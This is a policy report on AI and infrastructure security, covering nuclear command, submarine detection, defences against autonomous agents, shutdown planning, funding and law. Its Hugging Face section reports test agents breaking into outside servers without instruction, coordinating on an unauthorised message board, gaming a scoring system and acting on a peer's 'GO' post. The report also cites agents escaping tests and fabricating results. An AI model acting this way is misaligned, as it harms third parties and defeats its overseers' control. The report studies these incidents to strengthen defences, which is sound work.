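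Fast decisions are most dangerous for a country that plans to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. A leader who knows that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate can wait until a warhead explodes or the warning proves false. AI advisers may not help, since several war games and studies have found that large language models can contribute to escalation.

**Transmission.** In October 2010 a hardware fault cut US officers' normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for almost an hour. The United States has aircraft that can send launch orders if the ground links fail. Blocking an order seems easier than forging one, because a forger would need valid codes and have to deceive the crews. Even a country that entered these networks only to spy could alarm their owner, which might think the intruder was preparing for a first strike.

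### Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of the other's weapons would survive a surprise attack, so states hide weapons in submarines and on trucks. If AI could find them, a government might be tempted to strike first, or might fear that its enemy was about to.

Researchers and legislators in several countries take the threat to nuclear forces seriously. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, discussed by Su and colleagues, warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous systems threaten American submarines, and proposed adding truck-mounted missiles. Researchers at Tsinghua University in China have described a concern that US technology for tracking mobile launchers will threaten Chinese and Russian missiles once it matures. In 2023, a committee of the UK's House of Lords accepted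 that AI could endanger nuclear forces meant for retaliation.

AI could make submarines easier to find by combining many weak signals that human analysts would miss, such as faint sounds, disturbances in the water and satellite images. The main limits are physical, because AI can extract more from a recording but cannot recover a signal that the sensor never picked up. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so a satellite cannot see a deep submarine directly. Sound travels much further, but the quietest submarines are hard to distinguish from the noise of the sea. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to one-eighth.

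The size of the ocean also makes submarines hard to find. Suppose a submarine patrols an area of a million square kilometres, and underwater drones travel at 10 km an hour and can detect it within 5 km. Each drone searches 2,400 square kilometres a day, so covering the whole area once a day takes about 420 drones. If the detection range is only 1 km, it takes about 2,100. The drones would also have to surface or use slow acoustic links to report what they found, while the submarine moved on.

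Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to find because satellites can photograph them, and radar satellites can see through cloud. AI could search those images almost immediately, so the limit is how often the satellites pass. At 40 km an hour, a launcher can be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. With an image every five minutes, the area falls to about 35 square kilometres. Tunnels, decoys and forests also make the search harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, US-led forces hunted Iraq's mobile launchers for weeks without one confirmed kill, though today's sensors are far better.

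An attacker would also have to find almost every weapon at nearly the same time. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten launchers would have only a 35% chance of destroying all ten. A country that keeps only one submarine at sea has much less of this protection.

Mobile missiles therefore look more likely than submarines to become vulnerable, but nobody has publicly shown that they can track either force well enough for a disarming strike. Fear of being tracked could do harm before the technology works. Su and colleagues expect threatened states to build more missiles or plan to launch on warning, which would leave less time to catch a false alarm. Decoys, quieter submarines and irregular patrols are safer ways for states to restore confidence that their forces would survive.

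### What have states agreed about human control?

Several states have made political commitments to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, but no binding treaty requires them to do so. France, the United Kingdom and the United States set out the principle in a joint paper in 2022, and Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed it for China and the United States in November 2024. France, Pakistan, the UK and the United States also endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that includes human control of nuclear decisions, at a 2024 international summit on military AI. For Russia and India, Su and colleagues found support for the principle among experts and retired officers, which is weaker evidence of government policy than an official commitment.

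In December 2024 the US Congress passed a law making it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. A large majority supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The commitments mostly concern the final decision and say little about the earlier steps. A president who gives the order personally has kept human control in a narrow sense, even if an AI system raised the alarm, classified it as genuine and listed the options. SIPRI (2026) found so little clear official information about AI in Chinese, Indian and US nuclear systems that it had to rely partly on technical journals and media reports. SIPRI has suggested that states discuss red lines for the type and extent of AI they allow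 in these systems. One useful red line would bar any AI system from being the only source of a warning, and another would guarantee that officers can see the original sensor data. Governments could adopt both without revealing how their warning systems work, though rivals would find it hard to check that they had.

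## Would the same defences work against AI agents acting on their own?

Most of the same defences would work, because software patches, network barriers, offline backups and relief valves protect a system regardless of who is attacking it. A patched server is just as hard for an AI agent to enter whether a criminal, a government or the agent itself chose the target. Deterrents are less reliable, because an AI agent cannot go to prison and may continue an attack that a criminal would abandon as unprofitable. The hardest cases are agents that already have access to a network and agents more capable than anyone defending it.

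### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than its public products.

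The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud platform, and took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

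The table shows how ordinary security measures performed, based on OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI cuts the test off from the internet | Failed, because the agents could reach an internal service that was itself online |
| OpenAI staff pass on early warnings | Failed, because one team saw signs in late May but the leaders handling a related incident in July did not grasp the problem |
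| OpenAI monitors the agents' written reasoning | Not in use on this test |
| Hugging Face users keep their credentials secret | Failed, because the agents found working credentials on the public internet |
| Hugging Face detects intruders | Worked, but only after the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend |
| Hugging Face revokes credentials and rebuilds servers | Worked |

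Hugging Face had closed the way in and removed the intruders by 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who was running them. This is good evidence that a victim can detect and remove an intruder without knowing who, if anyone, chose the target.

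The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about an agent that is trying to do damage. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, but the agents may not have tried to alter them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company refined that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so this is not an independent test. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

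The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents. Some agents escaped from their tests or did things their users had not wanted. Others fabricated results, so the total does not measure how often agents have broken into systems.

### Limits that apply to any attacker

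Some defences rely on mathematical or physical limits that no amount of intelligence can change. Geist and Moon of RAND looked for such limits in a 2025 paper. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concludes from it that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences depend on constraints it cannot get round.

Computation is one such limit. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a trillion trillion guesses a second would need almost 11 million years to try them all. A clever attacker would look for a mathematical shortcut instead, and Anthropic's reported success in breaking lattice cryptography shows that experts can be wrong about whether one exists.

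A one-time pad avoids that risk. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. Without the key, an intercepted five-letter message could equally be "PUMPS" or "VALVE", and no amount of computing power can reveal which. But somebody has to deliver a new key safely for every message, so the method suits a few vital instructions better than a hospital's daily traffic.

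In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on these limits by imagining two people protecting a message from an AI whose abilities keep growing. In response, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, adopt stronger encryption and finally use a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that each layer uses up the attacker's time and computing power and makes detection more likely, but they do not claim that this makes anyone invulnerable.

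An AI could also persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would therefore require several people to approve an important action. If an AI had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of three people, it would persuade all three only 0.8% of the time. But with 500 independent attempts, it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule therefore works only if staff report failed attempts and somebody then prevents further ones. It also works less well if one convincing forgery can fool all three people.

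*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached equipment that had no internet connection. This is a strong objection to relying on any one safeguard, but it does not show that combining several would add little. The commentary also identifies the main attraction of hardening, which is that it would, if it worked, protect against criminals, hostile governments and uncontrolled AI, including open-weight models.

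### Speed, numbers and persistence

Criminals usually stop when an attack costs more than it is likely to earn, but OpenAI's agents often kept going. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In many cases the agents continued attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had found it. A defence that makes an attack expensive may therefore send a ransomware group elsewhere but only delay an agent. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible, but a hospital cannot check whether every developer does the same.

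The agents also shared what they found, so when one discovered a weakness, the others could use it too. In a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader imagines an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times human speed. It still could not guess a random key, but it could search for human mistakes on a scale no security team could match.

Defenders therefore have to respond faster. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. After a severe alert, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

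AI helped Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, and advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. AI companies could reduce this drawback of containment by approving incident responders in advance.

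### Agents already inside the network

Patches and outer barriers do little to stop AI agents that an organisation uses itself, because it gives them passwords and permissions. The organisation needs the controls it would use against a dishonest employee. For example, a hospital might use an agent to reorder drugs. The agent needs to read stock levels but has no need to change patients' prescriptions, so the hospital can withhold permission to change them. It can also require a pharmacist to approve any unusually large order, though this can delay drugs the hospital needs if the pharmacist is busy.

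Approvals also have to come from a source that other agents cannot imitate. In July, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. Training therefore offers some protection, but not enough to replace limits on access.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers also have to make the agents less likely to attack, and organisations that only use the agents can do little about that.

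### Two kinds of resilience to loss of control

Gruetzemacher considers incidents much worse than the July breach, in which OpenAI could stop the tests once it understood what was happening. He uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

One kind of resilience makes the worst outcomes harder to reach, so that people can still regain control, even with heavy losses. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission, with the check built into the hardware. Power stations would keep a physical shutdown switch that nobody could override through a network. A saboteur could also use the switch, so it would need guards.

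The other kind makes society able to survive its own emergency measures. To stop an AI that had spread widely, a government might shut down data centres, parts of the internet or, in the most extreme case, electricity. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know hospitals and food supplies can withstand it. Judged only by lives, a shutdown is worthwhile if

**chance the threat is real × chance the shutdown stops it × deaths it would prevent > deaths the shutdown causes**

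Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that an AI is about to kill 4,000 people and a 50% chance that a shutdown would stop it. The shutdown would save 100 lives on average. Leaders should not order it if it would cause 200 deaths because hospitals are unprepared, but they should if preparation cuts those deaths to 20. In a real emergency, nobody would know the probabilities. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer doubts that shutting down the internet would fully work, because the network is redundant and spread around the world.

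### A hospital during a cloud shutdown

Suppose a government shuts down all the data centres in a region for ten days, including those that run a hospital's records, staff logins and drug orders. The hospital still has power, and its own computers are undamaged.

| Service | Unprepared hospital | Prepared hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Staff logins | Computers lock staff out because they check passwords online | A server in the building checks passwords |
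| Patient records | Staff have no records | Staff read a local copy that is at most a day old |
| Laboratory results | Results stop arriving | Couriers bring printed results |
| Drug orders | Stocks of some drugs run out after five days | Staff order by telephone from a supplier that has practised this |

Preparing for ransomware helps with some of this, since staff will have practised working on paper. But the hospital may keep its backups in the cloud, where they are useful if criminals lock its own computers but can't be reached if the cloud itself is off. Even a local copy may be unreadable if the key that decrypts it is stored online.

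The hospital also cannot end the outage by working harder. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring services before removing the threat could let the AI start again, which might extend the outage from ten days to thirty. The hospital could not easily send patients to neighbouring hospitals either, because they may use the same data centres.

A government could put hospital services in separate data centres and shut those down last. But an uncontrolled AI might try to move to the ones still running, so these centres would need strict limits on which programs could run. Automatic circuit breakers would cut connections when AI systems interact dangerously fast, and Gruetzemacher also wants them to disconnect if anyone tampers with them. Disconnecting after tampering is safer against a runaway AI, but it lets attackers cause an outage, and a false alarm could cut off a hospital.

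Local logins and records would also help in ordinary cloud failures. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments of this kind would benefit society even if a new risk never appeared. A hospital would have to set up its local logins and records beforehand, because it could not download its records after the shutdown began.

### Agents more capable than their defenders

Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough against machines more capable than people, because nobody has experience of living with them. Her plan for defending against criminals depends partly on defenders using the newest models before attackers get equivalents. That advantage disappears if the attacker is itself the newest model. In July, Hugging Face faced an attack by a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone, so the part of the adaptation buffer that comes from attackers getting models later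 was zero.

Hugging Face still caught the agents, and it did much of the analysis with an open-weight model. This suggests that defenders do not always need a model as capable as the attacker's, but it is only one case. AISI's Zero Energy test is more concerning. OpenAI's newer models took over a hardened network that an earlier model could not, although nobody was defending the network during the test.

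A better test would be to run new agents against well-run, monitored networks whose defenders had only older models. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis would gain support if the agents kept failing as they improved, but Toner's doubt would look stronger if each generation got further. Investigations of real incidents would also help, especially if outsiders could run the models involved and examine their training data, as METR recommends.

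Such evidence could go out of date quickly. The commentary on the RAND report says that repeatedly reassessing and upgrading defences may take years, which would be too slow if AI improved very fast. It adds that a superintelligent AI might create weapons based on new science, and that hardening today's systems would not protect against them.

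## How much should be spent, on what first, and who should pay?

Nobody can calculate the right amount to spend, because nobody knows how likely a severe AI-enabled attack is, but it is easier to decide what to fund first. Governments and system owners should start now on cheap measures that would be worth having even without an AI threat, such as offline backups, and on useful measures that take years to finish, such as replacing old controllers. Small public operators will need grants, but large utilities and software companies can pay for most of their own security.

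### Why owners spend too little

An owner deciding how much to spend on security usually counts only its own losses. Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of its 2025 attack at about £196 million, while City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks* puts the total cost of the disruption at £1.9 billion. The difference includes the car maker's own lost production, but also business lost by its suppliers, who had no say in how it protected its network.

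Suppose, using invented figures, that a water company has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost the company £2 million and its customers £18 million. It could halve the expected harm by spending £200,000 a year on protection. That protection is worth £500,000 a year to everyone affected (5% × £20 million × 50%) but only £50,000 to the company, so a company that looks only at its own costs will refuse. Somebody else would have to contribute at least £150,000 a year for the company to break even.

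Security is also hard to observe. A company with a 5% yearly chance of a serious breach has a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to only 78%, so a board learns little from ten years without one. Politicians have a similar problem, because voters cannot see a secure network. MeriTalk reports that Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said it is "hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses".

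Public bodies have often delayed this spending. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* calls the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high", and minister Ian Murray blamed chronic underinvestment in IT, according to TechRadar's *UK Government pledges £210m to new cyber action plan*. NCSC head Richard Horne said organisations in general had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, ITPro reports.

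Some operators would pay if they could. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer saying that many local communities cannot afford the AI they need to find and patch their flaws. However, AI may be a smaller expense than staff. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run through AISI's hardened network cost $168, so a technician on $80,000 a year costs as much as nearly 500 such runs. A town given free AI would still need a technician to fix the long list of flaws it found.

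Open-source software has a different problem because its users get it free. A bank that pays a maintainer to repair a shared library also protects its rivals, so each user has a reason to wait for another to pay. As a result, many maintainers are volunteers, even when large companies depend on their work.

### Budgets and costed plans

The UK announced several new funds in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) covers cyber defence and biosecurity, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists further items from the Budget that followed. One fund pays for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (2026) points out that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be in use or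 how far they would act without human oversight.

In the United States, the main dispute is over the budget of CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. The Trump administration wants to cut it by $385 million and about 867 posts in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators recommend about $77 million more than in 2026. Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act would give infrastructure operators free use of frontier models.

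OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* is the largest commitment by an AI company. The US$1 billion effort will help US operators first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has separately promised grants of a similar size, but these will fund health research, jobs and community programmes as well as preparation for biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

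The table also includes older public programmes and three costed plans. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed *The Great Refactor* in 2025 to translate widely used open-source code into a memory-safe language. Threat Net, which health researchers proposed in 2023, would sequence samples from hospital patients to find unknown pathogens. The respirator figure is Esvelt's 34 million essential US workers multiplied by an assumed $50 each for a reusable respirator and filters.

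| Fund or plan | Amount | Date | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | October 2026 | AI agents for UK cyber defence, including a £25m fund for innovators | HM Treasury |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | October 2026 | AI tools to find flaws in UK infrastructure and businesses | HM Treasury |
| Government Cyber Action Plan | £210m | January 2026 | UK public services | City AM |
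| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | October 2026 | Investigating and responding to rogue AI agents in the UK | Professional Security |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | October 2026 | £100m for a laboratory, £65m for monitoring and medical countermeasures | HM Treasury |
| Army drones | £400m | October 2026 | New drone technology for the British Army | Professional Security |
| CISA, Senate proposal | About $2.68bn | November 2026 | The whole agency for fiscal 2027 | MeriTalk |
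| AI Cyber Defense Act | $100m | September 2026 | AI and technical help for US infrastructure, 2027–2031, if Congress provides the money | Starks |
| Rural and municipal electricity utilities | $250m | 2021 | Security grants and technical help, fiscal 2022–2026 | US infrastructure law |
| EU cybersecurity grants | €145.5m | June 2025 | Deployment and research, including €30m for healthcare | European Commission |
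| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1bn | September 2026 | Subsidised AI, training and support for essential services | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | At least $1bn | March 2026 | One year of grants, only partly for resilience | Observer |
| Safer code | $100m | 2025 | Plan to translate 100 million lines of code by 2030 | Institute for Progress |
| Early detection | $400m to $800m a year | 2023 | Plan for a US hospital sequencing network | Threat Net proposal |
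| Respirators | $1.7bn | Illustrative | One each for 34 million US workers | Arithmetic |

The amounts in this table cannot be meaningfully added together, because some are yearly budgets, others cover five years, and several are unfunded proposals. The UK figures may also overlap, since the £154 million Professional Security lists for strengthening cyber defences may include the £130 million for Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out that it gave no time frame.

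In-kind help is harder to value than cash. OpenAI's $1 billion includes access to its own products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the UK's biosecurity laboratory credits worth up to £200 million. If a hospital receives AI services priced at $100,000 but would have paid only $20,000 for them, the gift is worth $20,000 to the hospital. It might have preferred $20,000 in cash to pay somebody to test its backups.

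The US pilot is also small for the number of operators that need help. Its $100 million would come to $400 a year for each of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems if it were spread evenly over five years. The bill sensibly gives priority to small, rural, non-profit and publicly owned operators, but it would still reach few of them.

Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, told senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security. He is right that a badly chosen tool may protect nobody, but CISA also issues warnings, which depend on staff. Senator Elissa Slotkin objected that the proposed cuts would affect the programmes that warn utilities and states of threats, including July briefings about a threat to water systems. CISA already has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025.

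### When is a measure worth its cost?

A measure breaks even if it costs no more than the harm it prevents on average:

**most worth spending = chance of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss averted**

If an attack has a 1 in 3 chance of happening in the next year and would cause a $100 billion loss, a country could justify spending up to about $3.3 billion that year on measures that would avert 10% of that loss. If the chance is 1 in 50, the limit falls to $200 million.

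The one-in-three figure comes from Bridgewater's *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (13 November 2026) and refers to an economically destabilising attack. It is the judgement of a hedge fund with no established track record on this question. The $100 billion and 10% figures are illustrative and do not come from Bridgewater.

As reasons for concern, Bridgewater reports that zero-day exploits have roughly doubled since the first open models with serious hacking ability appeared, and that some companies lack the resources or incentives to protect themselves. But it admits that attacks are hard to track systematically. Investors may also have reason to assume a high risk, since preparing for an attack that never comes could cost them less than being caught unprepared.

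A year without such an attack would not show which estimate is right. Someone who starts out thinking that a 1 in 3 chance and a 1 in 50 chance are equally plausible has an overall estimate of about 18%, which puts the spending limit at roughly $1.8 billion. After that year, they should still give the higher figure about a 40% probability.

The limit applies to each addition to a budget as well as to the total. Suppose the first $1 billion averts 8% of the loss and a second $1 billion averts another 2%. At Bridgewater's odds, the first is worth $2.7 billion and the second only $0.7 billion. The country should therefore spend only the first $1 billion, even though the full $2 billion would also be within the limit.

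Long-lasting protection is easier to justify than a single year's calculation suggests. A $1 billion stockpile that lasts ten years costs about $100 million a year before storage and interest, so it could break even at odds of 1 in 50 if it averted a tenth of the loss. That tenth may be the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody has measured what share of a national disaster most of these measures would avert. An error in that share changes the answer as much as an error in the odds.

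A government might reasonably spend more than the rule allows to avoid a disaster the country could not recover from, just as households insure against fire even though premiums exceed the average payout. For a pandemic, officials would spend far too little if they counted only economic damage and not lives lost.

### What should come first?

The best measures to fund first are quick to put in place, useful even if AI attackers prove less dangerous than expected, and cheap for the protection they give. The table rates the main measures on these criteria. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

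| Measure | Time needed | Benefit if the AI threat proves small | Protection for the money | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet, offline backups, practice in manual operation | Days to months | High | High | Now |
| Paying people to check and patch open-source flaws | Months | High | High | Now |
| Cheap interceptor drones | Months | High | High for exposed bases | Now |
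| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Months to a year | Medium | High | Now |
| Respirators for essential workers | About a year | Medium | High in a severe pandemic | Now, in batches |
| Untargeted monitoring for new pathogens | One to two years | Medium | Uncertain | Keep current sites, expand as results improve |
| Replacing old controllers | Five years or more | High | Medium | Now, starting with the most exposed |
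| Rewriting code in safer languages | Years | High | Uncertain | Small critical components now, the rest later |
| AI agents that defend networks | Unknown | Medium | Unknown | Pilots now, wider use after tests |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps in most buildings | Years | Medium | Unknown | Trials now, mass purchase later |

Disconnecting exposed controllers gives more protection per pound than replacing them. Suppose £1 million could pay to disconnect exposed controllers at 500 small utilities or to replace them at two. If disconnection cuts each utility's yearly chance of a serious outage from 2% to 1%, it prevents five outages a year on average. If replacement cuts the chance from 2% to 0.2%, it prevents one outage about every 28 years. Replacement should still begin now because it takes so long. Owners can reduce the extra cost by choosing safer models when old ones wear out.

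Respirators take less time to buy, but there would be no time to order them once a pandemic began. A government could buy enough for hospital and power workers first, then add other groups each year. At an assumed $1,000 each, the powered respirators Esvelt prefers would cost $34 billion for all 34 million workers. That is 20 times as much as the simple reusable ones, so it may be best to keep the powered ones for the people in most danger.

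Waiting makes sense when a cheap trial could prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose that fitting far-ultraviolet lamps across a country costs $2 billion, that they have a 50% chance of doing little, and that a $20 million trial would settle the question. Buying them immediately would waste $1 billion on average. The trial costs a fiftieth of that, although while it runs, people may catch infections that the lamps would have prevented.

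AI-based cyber defence has better evidence, but mostly from small trials. Two UK government pilots helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That is a good reason to extend the scanning now, although the number of potential vulnerabilities is weak evidence of how many attacks the pilots prevented. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* finds that the strongest results for AI defence still come from controlled or pilot settings. The UK could therefore make later Cyber Shield funding conditional on the agents catching intruders on live networks without causing outages.

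### Who should pay?

Public grants suit operators that cannot pay and work that benefits everyone. CSIS wants Congress to fund open-source developers, smaller businesses and infrastructure operators, including local utilities. The usual objection is that grants reward neglect, because a council that put off its repairs gets money for work that a careful neighbour has already paid for itself. Governments can limit this by asking recipients to contribute if they can afford to, and by funding upkeep as well as new equipment so that careful councils benefit too. They also need to commit the money for several years, since a town cannot hire a technician on a grant that may be cut in the next budget.

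Large water and electricity companies can instead recover the cost through customers' bills, if their regulators agree. The people who benefit then pay, but households in smaller towns pay more. A security programme costing $300,000 a year adds $3 a year to each household's bills in a city of 100,000 households and $300 in a town of 1,000. A small national charge could spread the cost. American phone customers already pay a similar fee to support rural service. Regulators would still have to check what companies buy, because a company that earns a return on equipment may prefer new machines to staff training, even where training would protect more people.

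Making software companies liable for the harm their flaws cause would move the cost to those best able to prevent it. A new EU directive does this for some harm to individuals from defective software sold after 9 December 2026, but not for most business losses. Critics worry that, because every large program has flaws, liability could bankrupt small companies and deter volunteers. A narrower rule would meet most of this objection by protecting companies that follow good practice, such as patching known flaws promptly, and exempting unpaid open-source developers, as the EU directive largely does. Because court cases take years, liability would do more to improve future software than to pay for this year's repairs.

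Insurers can reward owners immediately for security, for example by charging a hospital less if it has tested its backups. But one flaw in a common product could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and many policies exclude attacks by states, so insurance might fail in the worst disasters. A government could cover losses above a set level in return for a fee, as Britain does for terrorist damage to commercial property, and offer that cover only to owners who meet basic security standards. Without those standards, the cover would give owners another reason to underinvest in security.

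A levy on AI developers would charge the companies that profit from models whose spread raises everyone else's security costs. A levy of 0.5% would raise $500 million a year on annual sales of $100 billion. The best objection is that it would miss many of the models attackers use. Most of the attackers the FBI observed using ARTEX chose Chinese models, and models that are free to download produce no sales to tax. The levy would also make AI slightly more expensive for defenders.

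But a levy can pay for shared defences even if it doesn't cover every dangerous model. For years, the United States charged oil companies a few cents a barrel to fund spill clean-ups, without having to predict which companies would cause spills. Voluntary commitments such as OpenAI's are quicker to arrange, but the company decides who gets help and provides much of it through its own products. A levy could instead pay for a competitor's tools or for a technician to work for a town.

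## Who has to act, and how can readiness be tested?

Software makers, operators, regulators, health agencies, AI developers and central government must each do work that the others cannot. The EU has put more of these duties into law than the United States, which relies heavily on voluntary arrangements. In both, small operators and old equipment often fall outside the rules. An organisation can meet many of its legal duties through paperwork alone, so a timed drill is much better evidence of readiness than a written plan.

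### Who does what?

| Who | Main work | What nobody may be covering |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers | Repair flaws and keep issuing updates | Products whose maker has stopped supporting them |
| Operators | Disconnect exposed equipment, keep backups, practise manual operation | Operators too small for the law to cover |
| Regulators | Set minimum standards and check them | Failures that start in a sector somebody else regulates |
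| Health agencies | Detect outbreaks, store respirators, lead the response | Early-warning networks that depend on donations |
| AI developers | Test models before release and help defenders first | Models from developers who promise neither |
| Central government | Fund shared defences and run national exercises | Coordination, if no agency is in charge |

In the attacks on European shop refrigerators, for example, nobody was responsible for keeping the systems secure. One manufacturer had stopped updating most of the affected systems. A butcher is too small to be covered by the EU's main cybersecurity law, and the firm that installed the cold room may be too. The EU's new product rules will not help much, because they mostly cover equipment sold from December 2027.

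CSIS finds that no single US agency is responsible for hardening government or private systems, and that 16 infrastructure sectors follow a patchwork of rules. A June 2026 executive order made the Treasury the lead agency for a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, with help from CISA and a NIST centre for AI testing. A water company that learns of a flaw could lose hours working out whether to call the Treasury, CISA or the Environmental Protection Agency.

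Governments also have a conflict of interest, because their spies can use unrepaired flaws. CSIS recommends that US agencies hold back none of the flaws they discover while reviewing new AI models, since a rival could probably find the same flaws within months.

### What does the law require?

The table gives dates and maximum fines from the laws as adopted, and from the UK bill as the government introduced it.

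| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations | Larger operators of essential services | Manage risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours | In force since May 2018 | £17m |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Adds data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers | First report within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Introduced November 2025, with most duties needing further regulations | £17m or 4% of worldwide turnover |
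| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Manage risks, keep backups, warn authorities within 24 hours | National laws due October 2024 | At least €10m or 2% of turnover for "essential" organisations |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products and software sold in the EU | Secure design, updates normally for at least five years, reports of exploited flaws within 24 hours | Reporting from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | €15m or 2.5% of turnover |
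| US electricity reliability standards | Owners of the main power grid | Control access, plan for incidents and recovery | Already mandatory | Over $1m per violation per day |
| US water law of 2018 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assess risks and certify an emergency plan every five years | In force | No general cybersecurity standard to enforce |
| US incident reporting law of 2022 | Infrastructure operators that CISA defines by rule | Report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | When CISA's final rule takes effect | No fixed fine, but CISA can issue subpoenas |

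Where a penalty has two figures, the higher one applies. A company with €1 billion in yearly sales could therefore face a fine of up to €25 million under the Cyber Resilience Act, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep issuing updates. The Act largely exempts volunteers who publish free code. This protects them from ruinous fines but does not reduce their backlog of repairs.

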